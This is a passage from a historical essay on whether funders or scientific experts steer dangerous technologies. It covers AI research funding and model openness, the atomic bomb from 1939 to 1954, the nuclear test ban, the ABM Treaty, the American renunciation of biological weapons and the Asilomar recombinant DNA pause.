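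Part of that rise must reflect the growth of computer vision as a whole, and a patent may describe a product that nobody ever makes. More importantly, the result concerns what researchers study and how others might use it, but doesn't show that any patron caused them to study it. Kalluri and colleagues thought the practice was normal across the field rather than limited to a few bad organisations. Researchers may have analysed people because a company or government wanted it, because photographs of people are plentiful, or because their supervisors did the same.

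### Does it make the result more dangerous?

Even clear evidence that patrons changed what researchers study would not show that they made the technology more dangerous. Military interest in the laser led to weapons research, but lasers are also useful for communication and measurement. A commercial patron may pay for a dangerous AI model, but it may also pay for research to make its models more reliable, since customers want that.

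A less obvious danger is that a patron's choices can leave harm unstudied. Oreskes pointed out that by neglecting marine biology, the Navy discouraged research on how its own technology affected sea animals. When oceanographers later wanted to measure the ocean's temperature by sending sound across it, public pressure forced them to study the effect on marine mammals first. Hardly any such studies had been done before, because they had nothing to do with the Navy's mission.

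Something similar could happen in AI if companies pay for research on what their models can do and neglect what could go wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues worry that academics will scrutinise the most powerful models less because they can neither build them nor examine them properly. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and made the code open source for only four. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as were released without any. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models.

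Patrons' effect on openness is easier to establish than their effect on what researchers study. The Navy classified maps, ARPA made the TRG laser programme secret, and private funding was associated with more patents and fewer papers. Secrecy can increase or reduce danger. Outsiders cannot check an AI developer's safety claim if they don't know how it trained the model, but publishing everything could help people who want to misuse the model.

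Besiroglu and colleagues therefore recommend that governments pay for more academic computing power, but give priority to research on safety, security and how models work, and that outside auditors get controlled access to the companies' systems. In effect, academics would gain a second patron with different priorities, but that patron would need a lot of money. The largest model of its type that an academic team had trained, a protein model called ProtT5-XXL, already ran on government supercomputers at Oak Ridge, but it used less than 1% of the computing power behind industry's largest.

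## The atomic scientists and the bomb, 1939 to 1954

Research funding mostly affects what people study. The atomic bomb also provides a test of the other four decisions, because the scientists involved tried to influence nearly all of them and wrote down what they wanted before they knew the outcomes.

### Keeping the idea quiet

Szilard began by applying for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934. Two years later he gave it to the British Admiralty so that it would stay secret. Ord finds that the patent had very few strategic consequences. In 1935 Szilard also suggested to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to one another. Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that the response was cool. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable,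 found secrecy alien, and suspected that he was after money because he took out patents.

Szilard's plan of spring 1939 came much closer to success. Laboratories would send papers on uranium to the journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought this went against scientific morality, but he agreed to hold back his own paper when Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, outvoted him. Two prominent British physicists and a Washington group working on similar experiments also promised support.

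Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and the plan collapsed. The French did not believe that every laboratory would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia physics. They had also learned of American press reports, and the secret seemed to be out already. And they worried that if others published first, they would have trouble raising money to develop nuclear power. Dependence on patrons therefore contributed to the refusal, but mistrust among scientists seems to have mattered more.

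A year later American physicists did censor themselves. The government would not do it for them, and an admiral suggested that they organise it themselves. Fermi reluctantly withheld his measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. Louis Turner at Princeton held back a paper that described, without his fully realising it, how to make plutonium for a bomb. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step of Turner's process. The resulting protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee of physicists controlled all publication on fission in the country.

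It is uncertain how much this censorship achieved. German physicists measured graphite wrongly and committed themselves to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that Fermi's figure, if published, might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Ord points out that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of graphite in a prominent American journal, and the Germans do not seem to have noticed. The scientists imposed the censorship without a patron's money or orders, which is good evidence that experts can control a technology while the research is cheap and few people can do it.

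### From $6,000 to $1.8 billion

By July 1939 Szilard wanted to build a reactor, which would take perhaps 50 tons of graphite and 5 tons of uranium. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* puts the cost at around $35,000. Columbia was reluctant to pay, and the Army and Navy both refused. Szilard then helped Albert Einstein write a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist, delivered it in October.

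Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. According to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*, its first grant was $6,000 in February 1940, of which the Army and Navy each provided half. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that private foundations were the main source of money for research on separating uranium and on the chain reaction in 1939 and 1940.

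Szilard tried to speed things up by threatening to publish. He sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a reactor, and Einstein (1940) wrote in a letter that Szilard's papers would appear in print "unless they are held up". The committee met again in April but would go ahead only in small steps. The threat was weak because publishing would have helped the German physicists whom Szilard feared, and he had already asked the journal to delay the paper.

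Physicists did not agree that a bomb was practical, so the slow start was not simply the fault of patrons who saw no use for physics. Niels Bohr said in 1939 that building one would mean turning the United States into one huge factory. A French estimate published that May put the uranium needed at 13 tons or more. Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, worked out that a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 might need only a pound or two. Ord notes that the American programme went two years without considering this kind of bomb.

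A British committee codenamed MAUD turned this idea into a plan for a bomb that would use 10 kilograms of uranium-235 and be ready in about two years. Vannevar Bush saw a draft of the committee's report in July 1941. Briggs had a copy too, but filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew to America to find out why nobody had answered, and told the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence what the report contained.

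On October 9 Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, the president told him to find out quickly whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production without further permission. The government moved to full commitment in stages over the following year. Ord puts spending at $15 million in the three years to September 1942 and $1.8 billion in the three years after that. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people.

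The timing of the large commitment fits the view that patrons decide and the view that experts are stronger equally well. Roosevelt made it when he saw a military use for the bomb, and within months of a distinguished group of scientists agreeing that it was feasible. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the British report's influence partly to its authors' high standing with Bush and Roosevelt. Roosevelt also relied on them for a cost estimate he could not check. The British estimated that a plant for making ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants for that type of bomb cost more than forty times as much. Roosevelt might have hesitated if he had seen an accurate estimate in 1941.

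Scientific uncertainty and Briggs's poor organisation therefore explain most of the two-year delay. Szilard could do little about it because he depended on the government. Foundations could pay for experiments, but the factories required government money.

### Who ran the work

At first scientists directed the research. In December 1941 Bush put Lawrence, Arthur Compton and the chemist Harold Urey in charge of competing ways to make bomb material. The Army took over plant construction in 1942 and nearly everything else by May 1943. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, allowed people to discuss only what they needed for their own jobs.

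Szilard objected to this and thought scientists should lead the project. In October 1942, Groves drafted a letter asking the attorney general to intern Szilard as an enemy alien until the end of the war. Groves dropped the idea after a hasty telegram from Compton, but kept Szilard under surveillance even when his own security officials recommended stopping because they had found nothing. Szilard kept his job but had little further influence on the work.

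In October 1941, Bush told Roosevelt that scientists in Britain advised on how to use the bomb as well as how to make it. Roosevelt chose to limit discussion of policy to Bush, his deputy James Conant, the vice-president, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff. Bush then told the atomic scientists not to consider policy. Ord thinks this was a large mistake, because the scientists had thought about the consequences longer than the politicians had. He suggests that the government could have asked for their written advice without promising to follow it.

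The pace of the work does not show whether the scientists or the Army had more power, because most of the scientists wanted to move as fast as the Army did. In January 1944 Szilard wrote to Bush asking him to hurry. He argued that the United States should use the bomb in the war, because otherwise the public would not grasp how destructive it was and would not accept the sacrifices needed for peace.

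### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, a group led by Robert Oppenheimer and Teller identified a danger that might have justified stopping work on the bomb altogether. They were studying whether an atomic explosion could set off a much larger one by fusing light atoms, the principle of the hydrogen bomb. Teller noticed that the heat would be greater than anything the earth had experienced. It could conceivably start the same reaction in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea, and the fire would then spread around the world.

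Some of the group did not take this seriously, but Oppenheimer did and told his superior, Compton. The scientists immediately made further calculations, which convinced them, including Teller, that the reaction could not sustain itself and had seemed possible only because Teller's assumptions were very cautious.

A few physicists thus decided for everyone alive that it was safe to go on. No general had asked for the check or could have judged the answer. This is the project's strongest example of experts deciding something because their patron did not understand it. In Germany, by contrast, the question reached Hitler. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a nuclear reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler sometimes joked about scientists setting the globe on fire.

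Ord credits the Americans with looking into the danger but criticizes the conditions in which they did it. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the scientists had a motive to find that the bomb was safe, because their country wanted it. He compares their calculation with one for Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Scientists at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, had spent far longer on the later calculation and knew more about the physics. But they expected an explosion equal to 5 million tons of TNT and got three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react.

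The comparison is useful but not decisive, because a mistake about the size of an explosion differs from a mistake about whether a reaction can spread without limit. The second kind would have mattered only if it was larger than the margin of safety. But Ord's remedies would have required few resources. A second team could have done the analysis independently, and another could have made the best possible case against going ahead. Neither step would have broken secrecy, so their absence was due more to poor organisation than to dependence on the Army.

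### Bohr's appeal to Roosevelt and Churchill

Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark, thought the bomb would cause an arms race unless the Soviet Union learned of it before its use and shared in controlling it. He was famous enough to reach national leaders, and he approached Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

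Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt and that Churchill then blocked the plan. If Roosevelt was convinced, he had changed his mind by September, when he and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and signed a short agreement that rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb. The agreement also called for enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

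Ord argues that, with hindsight, Bohr's plan carried little risk, because Soviet spies were already supplying the secrets. Nobody can know whether Stalin would have cooperated. The plan failed for two reasons. First, Bohr had prestige but nothing he could withhold, so he depended entirely on the goodwill of Roosevelt and Churchill. Second, for reasons of world politics, neither man trusted the Soviet Union enough. Better access might not have helped Bohr, since Bush and Conant, who had it, also wrote a memo on international control in September 1944.

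### Scientists against scientists

Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the reason many of the scientists had given for building the bomb. Joseph Rotblat had already left Los Alamos, but hardly anyone else stopped work.

Szilard tried to reach the new president, Harry Truman, but an aide sent him to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. The meeting went badly. By Szilard's account, Byrnes said the country had spent two billion dollars and Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Byrnes also thought the bomb would make Russia "more manageable" after the war.

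Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had set up an Interim Committee to advise on the bomb. Byrnes represented Truman on it, but its members also included Bush, Conant and Karl Compton, Arthur's physicist brother. On June 1 it also heard from executives of DuPont, Westinghouse and two other companies that had worked on the project. That day the committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

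Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, answered ten days later in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that neither secrecy nor control of uranium would preserve the American monopoly for more than a few years. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union took four.

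They opposed a surprise attack on Japan whether or not an international agreement was possible. If it was possible, a surprise attack would destroy the trust that an agreement required, and it would be better to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island in front of the world's representatives. If agreement was impossible, an arms race would start as soon as others knew that the bomb worked, so the United States should delay that moment and increase its lead. They answered Byrnes's point about money by saying that the country had stockpiled poison gas without using it, and that the public would understand that some weapons are only for extreme emergencies.

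The physicist James Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. One of Stimson's aides falsely told Franck that Stimson was out of town, according to *The Franck Report* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017). Arthur Compton attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives that using the bomb would probably save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report.

Four other scientists, Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Fermi, advised the opposite. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), they told the Interim Committee that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They admitted that their colleagues disagreed, and said that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems. They also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before it was used and asking how they could cooperate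 over it.

On June 21 the Interim Committee agreed with the scientists about using the bomb. On Russia, the Department of Energy reports, the committee decided only that Truman should mention a new weapon when he met Stalin at Potsdam. Officials took the scientists' advice where it matched their own June 1 decision, and adopted much less of it where it did not. This supports the more sceptical of Haas's two theories, that leaders defer to advice that serves the aims they already have.

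In July Compton had Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, poll its scientists. About two-thirds of those eligible voted. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these results:

| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then offer surrender again before full use | 69 | 46% |
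| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese present, then offer surrender again before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but do not use it in war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

More than four-fifths of respondents wanted some kind of demonstration first, but nearly nine-tenths chose an option that allowed full use in the end, so both sides could claim a majority. The most popular answer was also vague, because a "military demonstration" in Japan might mean bombing a Japanese base.

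Szilard meanwhile drafted a petition. Its first version opposed using the bomb at all, but he toned it down to win signatures. The July 17 version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues in Chicago signed it with him. Teller meant to circulate it at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business meddling in such politics. The Army stopped people from circulating it at Oak Ridge.

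The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces what happened to Szilard's petition. Groves insisted on official channels, so Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who sent it to Groves through Groves's deputy. Groves kept it until August. An assistant in Stimson's office then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it.

Groves had begun looking for evidence against Szilard while the petition was still circulating, writing on July 4 to Lindemann, Szilard's old employer at Oxford. Later lists in the project's files sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date their employment ended. Ord says that Groves fired many of the signers. The lists lend some support to this, but by themselves they don't show who was fired and who left because their war work was over.

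The scientists' dependence explains why their petition never reached the president, since they were only allowed to send it through the man who most wanted to stop it. Their disagreement had done as much damage in June, when those with official positions told the government that the bomb had to be used. Even if the scientists had been united, they might have failed, because the Interim Committee had made up its mind before its scientific advisers reported.

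### Civilian control and the Baruch Plan

Once the bomb was public, scientists could talk to newspapers and Congress, and many could return to university jobs. In the autumn of 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving military officers run the new atomic agency and set heavy penalties for breaking secrecy. Younger scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations and lobbied against it, although Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence had at first supported it. Congress passed a rival bill, which became the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 and gave control to a commission of five civilians, advised by a committee of scientists.

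The scientists' campaign for civilian control succeeded when they depended least on the Army. But Truman also came to favour civilian control, so they did not force it on an unwilling government. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 changed who managed the laboratories and factories, but it left the president to decide how many weapons to make and kept severe penalties for revealing secrets.

For a few months the scientists' ideas about international control became official policy. In January 1946 Byrnes had Dean Acheson, his deputy, set up a committee on the subject, which asked consultants led by Oppenheimer for a proposal. The consultants wanted an international authority to own or manage the world's uranium mines and its dangerous nuclear plants, so that no country could secretly make bombs. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June, added that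 violators should be punished swiftly and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment.

The Soviet Union answered with its own plan, in which countries would first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and then work out how to enforce the ban. Under this plan the Americans would have lost their monopoly before getting any inspections, while under Baruch's the Soviets would have had to accept inspections while the Americans still had bombs. Negotiations had failed by the end of the year.

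Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. The two governments had conflicting aims in many parts of the world and had trusted each other less and less since early 1945. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope of an agreement. Baruch's changes may have made matters worse, but it is hard to believe that Stalin would have accepted Oppenheimer's version. In this case the experts did persuade their patron, at least for a while, but competition between states prevented an agreement.

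### The hydrogen bomb

After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether the United States should rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Oppenheimer chaired the committee of advisers, whose members included Conant, Fermi and Isidor Rabi.

The eight members who met that October all advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They doubted that the existing design would work and preferred to spend the effort on ordinary atomic bombs. Six of them wrote that nobody should ever build the hydrogen bomb, because it could hardly be used without killing civilians on an enormous scale. The other two, Fermi and Rabi, also condemned it, but wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. A majority of the commissioners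 also opposed the crash programme. On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

Truman overruled the scientific advisers on the hydrogen bomb within three months, although they were eminent, officially appointed and agreed on the main point. This appears to refute the view that experts have more bargaining power than their patrons, but physicists as a whole were divided. Teller and Lawrence campaigned hard for the bomb, so Truman could reject one group of physicists and still have another to build it. The advisers also didn't organise a refusal to work, and one of them, Fermi, went to Los Alamos in the summer of 1950 to help with the calculations.

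The president had decided that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, but its pace depended largely on a scientific discovery. Teller's original design looked hopeless, and in early 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different one. Oppenheimer then withdrew his technical objections and later called the new design "technically so sweet" that one could not argue with it. The United States tested a device based on the new design in November 1952.

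Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb because he knew that the Russians could probably build one too. Few politicians would have wanted to explain why only the Russians had it. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who was working on the Soviet version by then, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, Fermi and Rabi's pledge would have failed even with Truman's support. But American officials did not know in 1950 how Stalin would respond, and they never tested the offer.

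### Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer continued to advise the government until December 1953, when the commission suspended his security clearance. The charges concerned his communist friends and relatives before and during the war, whom officials had known about for years, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After a hearing in the spring of 1954, a board of three found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. It called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. On June 29 the commissioners upheld the result four to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to run out.

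The majority of the commissioners said they ruled against Oppenheimer because of his character and associations, not his opinions. This had some basis, because he had admitted lying to security officers during the war. But the government had employed him for a decade with most of that information in its files. The difference by 1954 was that he had made powerful enemies, including Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman and an early supporter of the hydrogen bomb. In 2022 the energy secretary annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

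A security clearance is a critical resource, in Pfeffer and Salancik's sense, for an adviser on secret weapons. In 1954 the government was the only supplier of clearances and had wide discretion to revoke them. After losing his, Oppenheimer kept his post as head of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which did not depend on the Atomic Energy Commission. He could still think and speak about physics, but he could no longer read the documents on which nuclear advice depended. Other scientists could see what had happened to him, though there is no way to count the objections they withheld.

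### Did the scientists do any good?

Ord, whose account mostly stops at 1945, concludes that the atomic scientists showed foresight and had some notable successes, but did not obviously make things better overall. He counts among the successes their secrecy about graphite and plutonium, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal that members of Franck's circle founded to warn the public. He weighs these against their technical work, which helped the Soviet Union build its bomb because spies passed on so much of it. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

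The verdict seems fair, although the scientists' foresight was more mixed than it suggests. Franck's group was right about how soon other countries would catch up. But it also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to resist, and Japan announced its surrender nine days after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union had entered the war in between, so the bombs may not have been the only cause. In 1944 Szilard thought that using the bomb would help to secure peace, but by 1945 he feared that it would start an arms race. Both effects may be real, and Ord does not claim to know which was larger.

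The scientists also did not act as a group. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Russians detailed plans of the plutonium bomb, was a physicist acting on his political beliefs, as Szilard was. Teller got the hydrogen bomb he wanted. These men and Bohr had such different aims that it probably makes little sense to ask whether their combined influence was good.

The balance depends mainly on what would have happened without the early campaign for a bomb. If Belfield is right that the scientists brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, that effect was far larger than anything they achieved afterwards, and they had it before the Army took over. If Britain's report would have persuaded Roosevelt without them, they bear less responsibility, although scientists wrote that report too. Einstein came to regret his part, and told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he "would have done nothing" if he had known the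 Germans would fail.

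## When restraint succeeded: arms control and biology

The atomic scientists mostly failed to change what governments did with the bomb, but other scientists later asked for limits and got them. Between 1963 and 1975, the American government stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, agreed not to build a national missile defence and gave up biological weapons. Biologists also postponed some of their most promising experiments. Belfield had cases like these in mind when he objected to judging scientists' influence by the failures of 1945.

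### Moving the tests underground

Fallout from the Castle Bravo test of 1954 landed on an inhabited atoll and on a Japanese fishing boat. In *Not just Oppenheimer*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2024) describes how the American government hid the harm to the islanders. It could not hide the harm to the fishermen, who sailed home with radiation sickness, and one of whom died.

In St. Louis, scientists and their neighbours collected 320,000 baby teeth and found in them strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests that the body absorbs much as it does calcium. Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos before the end of the war, calculated that the United States was greatly understating the radioactivity from the tests. *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (Gronlund, 2023) reports that press coverage of his findings increased the public's anger. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling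 began an appeal for an end to testing, and 11,000 scientists around the world signed it within months.

Governments kept testing nuclear weapons. In 1961 Andrei Sakharov told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that most of the large tests he planned were unnecessary. By Sakharov's account, Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. Two years later, Khrushchev and President John F. Kennedy agreed to ban all tests except those underground. Sakharov's argument was no stronger than in 1961, but the Cuban missile crisis had since brought both leaders close to nuclear war.

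Both countries also gave up little by signing the treaty. They continued developing weapons underground, which the treaty allowed. Each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance, so neither had to admit foreign inspectors. A ban on underground tests would have required inspections, and the two sides could not agree on how many. France and China did not sign, and continued atmospheric testing until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The scientists had helped end the fallout from American, Soviet and British tests, but had not slowed the arms race much.

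### How an argument against missile defence reached Moscow

In the early 1960s both superpowers were working on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to destroy incoming nuclear missiles. A group of American physicists and economists thought such a defence could make a country less safe, although most people assumed it could only make a country safer.

In *The emergence of cooperation*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992) calls this group an epistemic community in Haas's sense. He also found that it consisted of several factions, united mainly by opposition to their rivals. This counts a little against Cross's idea that only united groups have much influence. Some members had changed their minds through government work. The engineer Jerome Wiesner, for example, was staff director of the Gaither study, which had warned of Soviet missiles, and the work convinced him that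 no defence could really protect Americans in a global nuclear war.

The group argued that a country facing a new defence would simply build more missiles, which was cheaper than building the defence. It also argued that defences could encourage a first strike in a crisis. In an example with invented numbers, two countries each have 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 100. Against a full attack the defence is nearly useless, because 900 warheads get through. But if one country strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's warheads on the ground, its defence can stop the remaining 100. The defence is therefore far more useful to the side that strikes first, which gives both sides a reason to do so.

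American scientists took these arguments to the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where the first one took place in 1957. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for that first meeting. The scientists supposedly came as individuals, although the Soviet government chose its delegates, watched them and hoped they would spread propaganda. Before Pugwash, Soviet and American scientists had almost no chance to discuss nuclear weapons with one another.

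In January 1964, at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, Jack Ruina, a former head of ARPA, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical, but later that year, after more informal meetings with Americans, he was more sympathetic. From 1965 a smaller Soviet-American group met regularly for ten years. Its organisers were Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

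Some of the Soviet participants, or their superiors, knew the country's leaders personally, and the government followed the discussions. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting ABMs while a military official in the same delegation argued against it. Their disagreement came to the leaders' attention. Soviet officials attended a meeting of Doty's group that December.

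### Warheads in the suburbs

The American scientists still had to persuade their own government. President Lyndon Johnson decided in 1967 to deploy a missile defence, although his science advisers had told him that an enemy could easily defeat it and would respond by building more missiles. He was under pressure from Richard Nixon, who said that the Soviet Union was ahead.

The Army then helped the scientists by mistakenly planning to put 13 of its 17 sites for nuclear-armed interceptors near large cities. Gronlund describes how scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, near one proposed site outside Chicago, gave local campaigners fact sheets and talks. Defence officials who came to explain the project met a well-informed and angry audience. In 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, both senior government advisers, explained in *Scientific American* how decoys and other tricks could defeat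 the system. Members of Congress whose voters were already complaining now also had a technical case against the system.

President Nixon moved the interceptors away from the cities in 1969. Even so, the Senate approved the first two sites only on the vice-president's tie-breaking vote. Von Hippel thinks the close vote persuaded the administration to use the system as a bargaining chip. Public opinion influenced arms control at other times too. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, a statistical study of American policy in the Cold War, found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant reason the government sought arms talks.

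The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two defended sites, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one with 100 interceptors.

### Were the meetings necessary?

In passages from his conclusion included in the reader's notes *Adler: The Emergence of Cooperation* (2008), Adler says the American experts helped to plan the American bargaining position, proposed ways to verify an agreement and were "instrumental in transmitting arms control ideas to the Soviet Union". Shortly before his death, Millionshchikov drafted a report that credited the treaty partly to the informal talks, although he had helped to run them and so had an interest in their success.

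The meetings quite likely changed some Soviet scientists' minds, but it is much less certain that the treaty required the meetings. Very little direct evidence survives of Soviet scientists putting the case to their leaders, though such a secretive government would be expected to leave little. The leaders could also have heard the same arguments from American negotiators. Soviet officials did eventually speak of missile defence in American terms, but perhaps only because this made the Americans easier to deal with.

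Adler lists several other reasons the Soviet leaders had to sign, including the American lead in technology, the wish for recognised equality with the United States, better relations with the West and savings for the civilian economy. The strongest reason to doubt the scientists' influence is that Soviet engineers may already have told their leaders that the ABMs would not work. In that case, the leaders would lose little by giving them up, and the scientists' warnings made little difference. If the leaders still had hopes for the technology, those warnings may have been decisive for the Soviet negotiating position. The surviving evidence fits both possibilities about equally well. Even in the second case, bargaining might eventually have led to a similar treaty without Pugwash.

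Historians of arms control also warn against explaining the ABM Treaty by a single idea. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the search for stability cannot fully explain the negotiations, because both superpowers also wanted to preserve their dominance over everyone else. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served people with different goals. The ABM Treaty appealed to supporters of disarmament, supporters of stability and people who wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union.

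The treaty's direct effect was modest. The Soviet arsenal kept growing quickly after 1972, and each side was on its way to 10,000 warheads on long-range missiles. The United States withdrew in 2002. But the treaty was part of the first agreement between the two countries to limit their strategic weapons, and it made later talks easier. The experts had given both governments a reason to accept a limit that would do neither of them much harm.

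### Nixon gives up biological weapons

The American biological weapons programme is the clearest case of a patron stopping its own work after an expert advised it to. The Army had been developing germ weapons since 1943. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, learned about them in 1963 while consulting for the government's arms control agency. When he asked an officer what they were for, the officer said they would be much cheaper than nuclear weapons.

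Meselson thought the United States should give up biological weapons because they were cheap. He reasoned that the United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it had nothing to gain by showing them how to kill a city's population cheaply. He spent the next six years making this case. In 1967 he helped to organise a petition that about 5,000 scientists signed, but President Johnson did not change the policy.

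In January 1969 Henry Kissinger, whom Meselson knew from Harvard, became Nixon's national security adviser, and Meselson began sending him papers. Others also wanted a change. Congress was worried about chemical weapons after a nerve gas test in Utah apparently killed thousands of sheep. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons, and the president's science advisers recommended ending the offensive germ programme. The military chiefs wanted to keep part of it. On November 25, 1969, Nixon renounced biological weapons, restricted research to defence and ordered the stocks destroyed.

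Nixon gave up very little by ending the germ weapons programme. The weapons were slow and depended on the weather, few commanders wanted them, and he could threaten any attacker with nuclear weapons. But all this had been true for years, and three presidents before him had kept the programme going, so it does not fully explain why he stopped it. Meselson contributed by showing the government that stopping was in its own interest, which is what Haas thought experts could do for leaders who had not worked out their interests themselves.

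The decision also led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the weapons worldwide but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a far larger programme than the American one. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson at first found this plausible, but later led the scientific team that disproved it.

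American officials accused the Soviet Union in 1980 of violating the ban on germ weapons, but the United States did not restart its own offensive programme, because it had not needed the weapons in the first place. If competition steered both patrons and experts, the United States should have resumed the programme once it suspected that its rival had the weapons.

### The biologists' pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues were alarmed, and he postponed the experiment.

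In July 1974 Berg and ten other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

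Szilard had asked physicists for something similar in 1939 and failed, even though he feared a greater danger. His request came from two refugees with little standing, had no end date and concerned a weapon that Germany might build. Berg's came from the heads of the best laboratories in the field, at a time when no war was approaching. The pause was meant to last only until a meeting the following year, so a laboratory that waited would lose a few months, as would its competitors.

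The organisers made agreement easier by leaving biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

### Rules that came with the grants

Scientists can keep up a voluntary pause for a few months, but permanent rules need an enforcer. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines are still in force. They are a condition of NIH awards and apply to institutions that receive NIH support and do this kind of research (NIH, 2026). A university that breaks the rules on one project can therefore put its other grants at risk.

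Enforcement was imperfect even there. Researchers at the University of California in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it as safe for the purpose. They destroyed the material, but outsiders learned of the breach only months later, in 1977.

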